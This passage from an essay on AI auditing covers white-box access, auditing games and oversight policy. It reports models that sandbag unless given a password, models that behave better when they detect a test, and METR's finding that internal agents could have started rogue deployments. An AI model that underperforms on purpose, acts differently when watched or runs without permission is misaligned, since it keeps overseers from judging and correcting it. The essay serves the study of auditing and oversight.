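| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last tool in the table needs access to the model's internals, and it hurt performance the most. Other white-box tools, which read or change the internals, did better on some models. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of discouraging confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

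Auditors may still need the weights, because the three best tools give a tester more control than an ordinary chat window does. To make a model continue raw text, for example, the tester has to leave out a chat service's usual formatting, which is easy with downloaded weights. So part of the benefit of the weights may come from controlling exactly what goes into the model rather than from seeing inside it.

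The agent's weaknesses also affected the scores. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text without a helper, it never did. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident. None of their tools let the agent search the training data, so AuditBench doesn't show how much the data helped in the earlier game.

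Two other studies found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on the model and the flaw. In *Pando* (2026), questioning a model worked at least as well as every white-box method when the model explained itself truthfully. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box methods helped an agent find planted racial biases, but one made the agent worse at finding biases about age.

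### Models that hide what they can do

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test, which could lead a developer or regulator to think that a dangerous model is harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag. The team also gave models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

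The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

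After the auditors fine-tuned a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it performed at its full ability. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may therefore not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a service that allows it, so this result is a stronger argument for deep access than anything in AuditBench. However, improvement after fine-tuning doesn't reliably identify sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too.

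With one team of auditors and so few models, Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often such methods would work in practice. They also trained the models to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arose by accident could be easier to detect, particularly if the model wrote down its reasoning.

### When more questions can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors who can't see inside a model can make up for it with more questions or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks, varying each network's size, how much of the target model it had access to and how many questions it could use.

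In the first task, the network estimated how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The answers already contain the information the auditor needs, but a small sample of them gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose a hiring model accepts about half of all applicants, and an auditor submits 50 applications from each group. The standard error of the measured gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, so a real difference of five percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to 0.01.

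The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored each network by how reliably it ranked a dishonest answer above an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A network given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many questions it used. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the inner layers added roughly another 0.11. An auditor with a copy of the weights wouldn't need any of this, because she could put the question to the model herself.

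The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The networks scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no view of the model's inner layers. They scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and the same view. But networks that scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained to detect averaged only 0.67 on other types. An auditor who tested a lie detector on only one type of lie could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy.

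The models in the first two tasks were tiny and used artificial data, so those figures don't carry over to commercial chatbots. The comparison is still useful for negotiating access. A developer that won't give access to its model's internals could reasonably offer an auditor of hiring bias thousands of free queries instead, but that offer would be of little use to an auditor who suspected the developer of faking the answers.

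### Why auditors also need documents

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only ask a model questions will miss too much. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can prove that a failure exists but not that there are no others. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

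With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt that current tools for interpreting a model's internals help as much as Casper and colleagues hoped, but the sandbagging game supports their view that fine-tuning helps.

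They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's tests. This helps auditors design better tests and avoid repeating earlier ones. More importantly for accountability, auditors can use it to link a flaw to a decision, for example by showing that the developer had seen the problem before release.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system gives direct evidence of how it behaves in practice and exposes less of the developer's confidential information than fuller access would. The two papers are largely compatible, since the minimum can still be too little for some purposes.

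More recent models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which gives auditors another reason to look inside them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect in OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning in this way.

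Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough either. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, but measurements of its activations suggested it suspected this in 6.5%. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show the evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 experiment is good evidence that the problem is real.

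### Access without publishing the weights

Developers worry that auditors who receive the weights might leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the risk.

A developer could build a special API that lets auditors run white-box tests on its servers without copying the weights. This is difficult because an auditor who can request enough internal values may be able to reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts could also require confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

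All three arrangements make auditors more dependent on the company, which can decide whom to admit, how long they stay and which model they see. A confidentiality agreement that protects trade secrets may also prevent an auditor from publishing the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. Other researchers can't repeat the test as they could with published weights. But a supervised visit to the company's offices could reveal much more about its conduct than a public release would.

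### New York's hiring audits

Good access achieves little if nobody has to conduct an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These should be among the easier audits to perform, because Goyal and colleagues found that measuring such bias mainly requires enough data.

The law has nevertheless been hard to assess from outside, because employers have considerable freedom to interpret its scope. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, takes its title from this problem. If an employer has posted no audit, a job applicant can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software. An agency with the power to inspect employers' software could find out. A public list of employers that use such software would also help applicants see which audits were missing.

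### Who audits the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments of frontier AI still use only public information and products. When developers grant more access, they usually negotiate private contracts and can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns.

The evaluator METR got better access in a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's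 knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withhold or anonymise any of their confidential information. METR mentioned that they had done so only where it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its information. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also avoided drawing attention to comparisons between them, so a customer can't use the report to choose the safest company.

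METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". In Bovens's terms, METR could question the developers and publish a judgement, but the developers had no duty to take part, and METR had no power to impose consequences.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding system. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

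- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly assess a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and has them examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** require auditors to take much less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at either level.

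This scale would help readers of an audit, because a clean report at level 1 doesn't mean anyone checked whether the company was lying. Under the proposal, auditors would also examine how companies make safety decisions. Companies could publish a shortened report, while their boards, and sometimes regulators, received the full one. Brundage and colleagues write mainly about closed models and say only part of the plan applies to developers that release their weights.

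An auditor has a reason to please a developer that pays it. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of the evaluators who inspect them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, setting waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and preventing developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a government-backed body to supervise the auditors, as one does for American accounting firms. Staff of METR and Apollo, among others, contributed to the proposal, so some of its supporters would probably gain work from it.

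In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that promises outside assessments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit.

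The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could commission a thorough investigation, another could hire the firm that had designed its safety controls to check a few of them, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

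Government testers could examine DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because the weights were public, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

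Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, but they can face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had sought informal reports from officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If neither the tests nor the rules for them are public, outsiders can't tell whether such pressure has affected the results.

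Compulsory audits would at least stop companies from quietly dropping out. California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before enacting it, but OpenAI has since endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The value of such a law would depend on the access it guaranteed and who chose the auditor. Even well-equipped auditors would face the problem that AI evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* describes.

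### Permission to test

People who download a model's weights can test it without asking the developer, subject to the licence and the law. Someone who tests a closed model needs an account, which the company can cancel, and may have to break the company's rules to do useful work. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, had to get around the safeguards of two closed models to show that the models had memorised books. A company could treat similar work as a breach of its terms and threaten to sue.

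Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and developers provide "safe harbors", legal protections for people who audit or research AI safety in good faith. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to avoid a gap in which a careless test harms someone and nobody is liable. These limits are sensible for professional auditors who handle dangerous material, but they could exclude unaccredited journalists and independent researchers, who are the least able to negotiate access or pay for a legal defence.

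A company that promised not to sue a researcher could still close her account after an embarrassing finding. To protect access, developers would also need to commit to keeping good-faith testers' accounts open and to having someone outside the company hear appeals when they close one.
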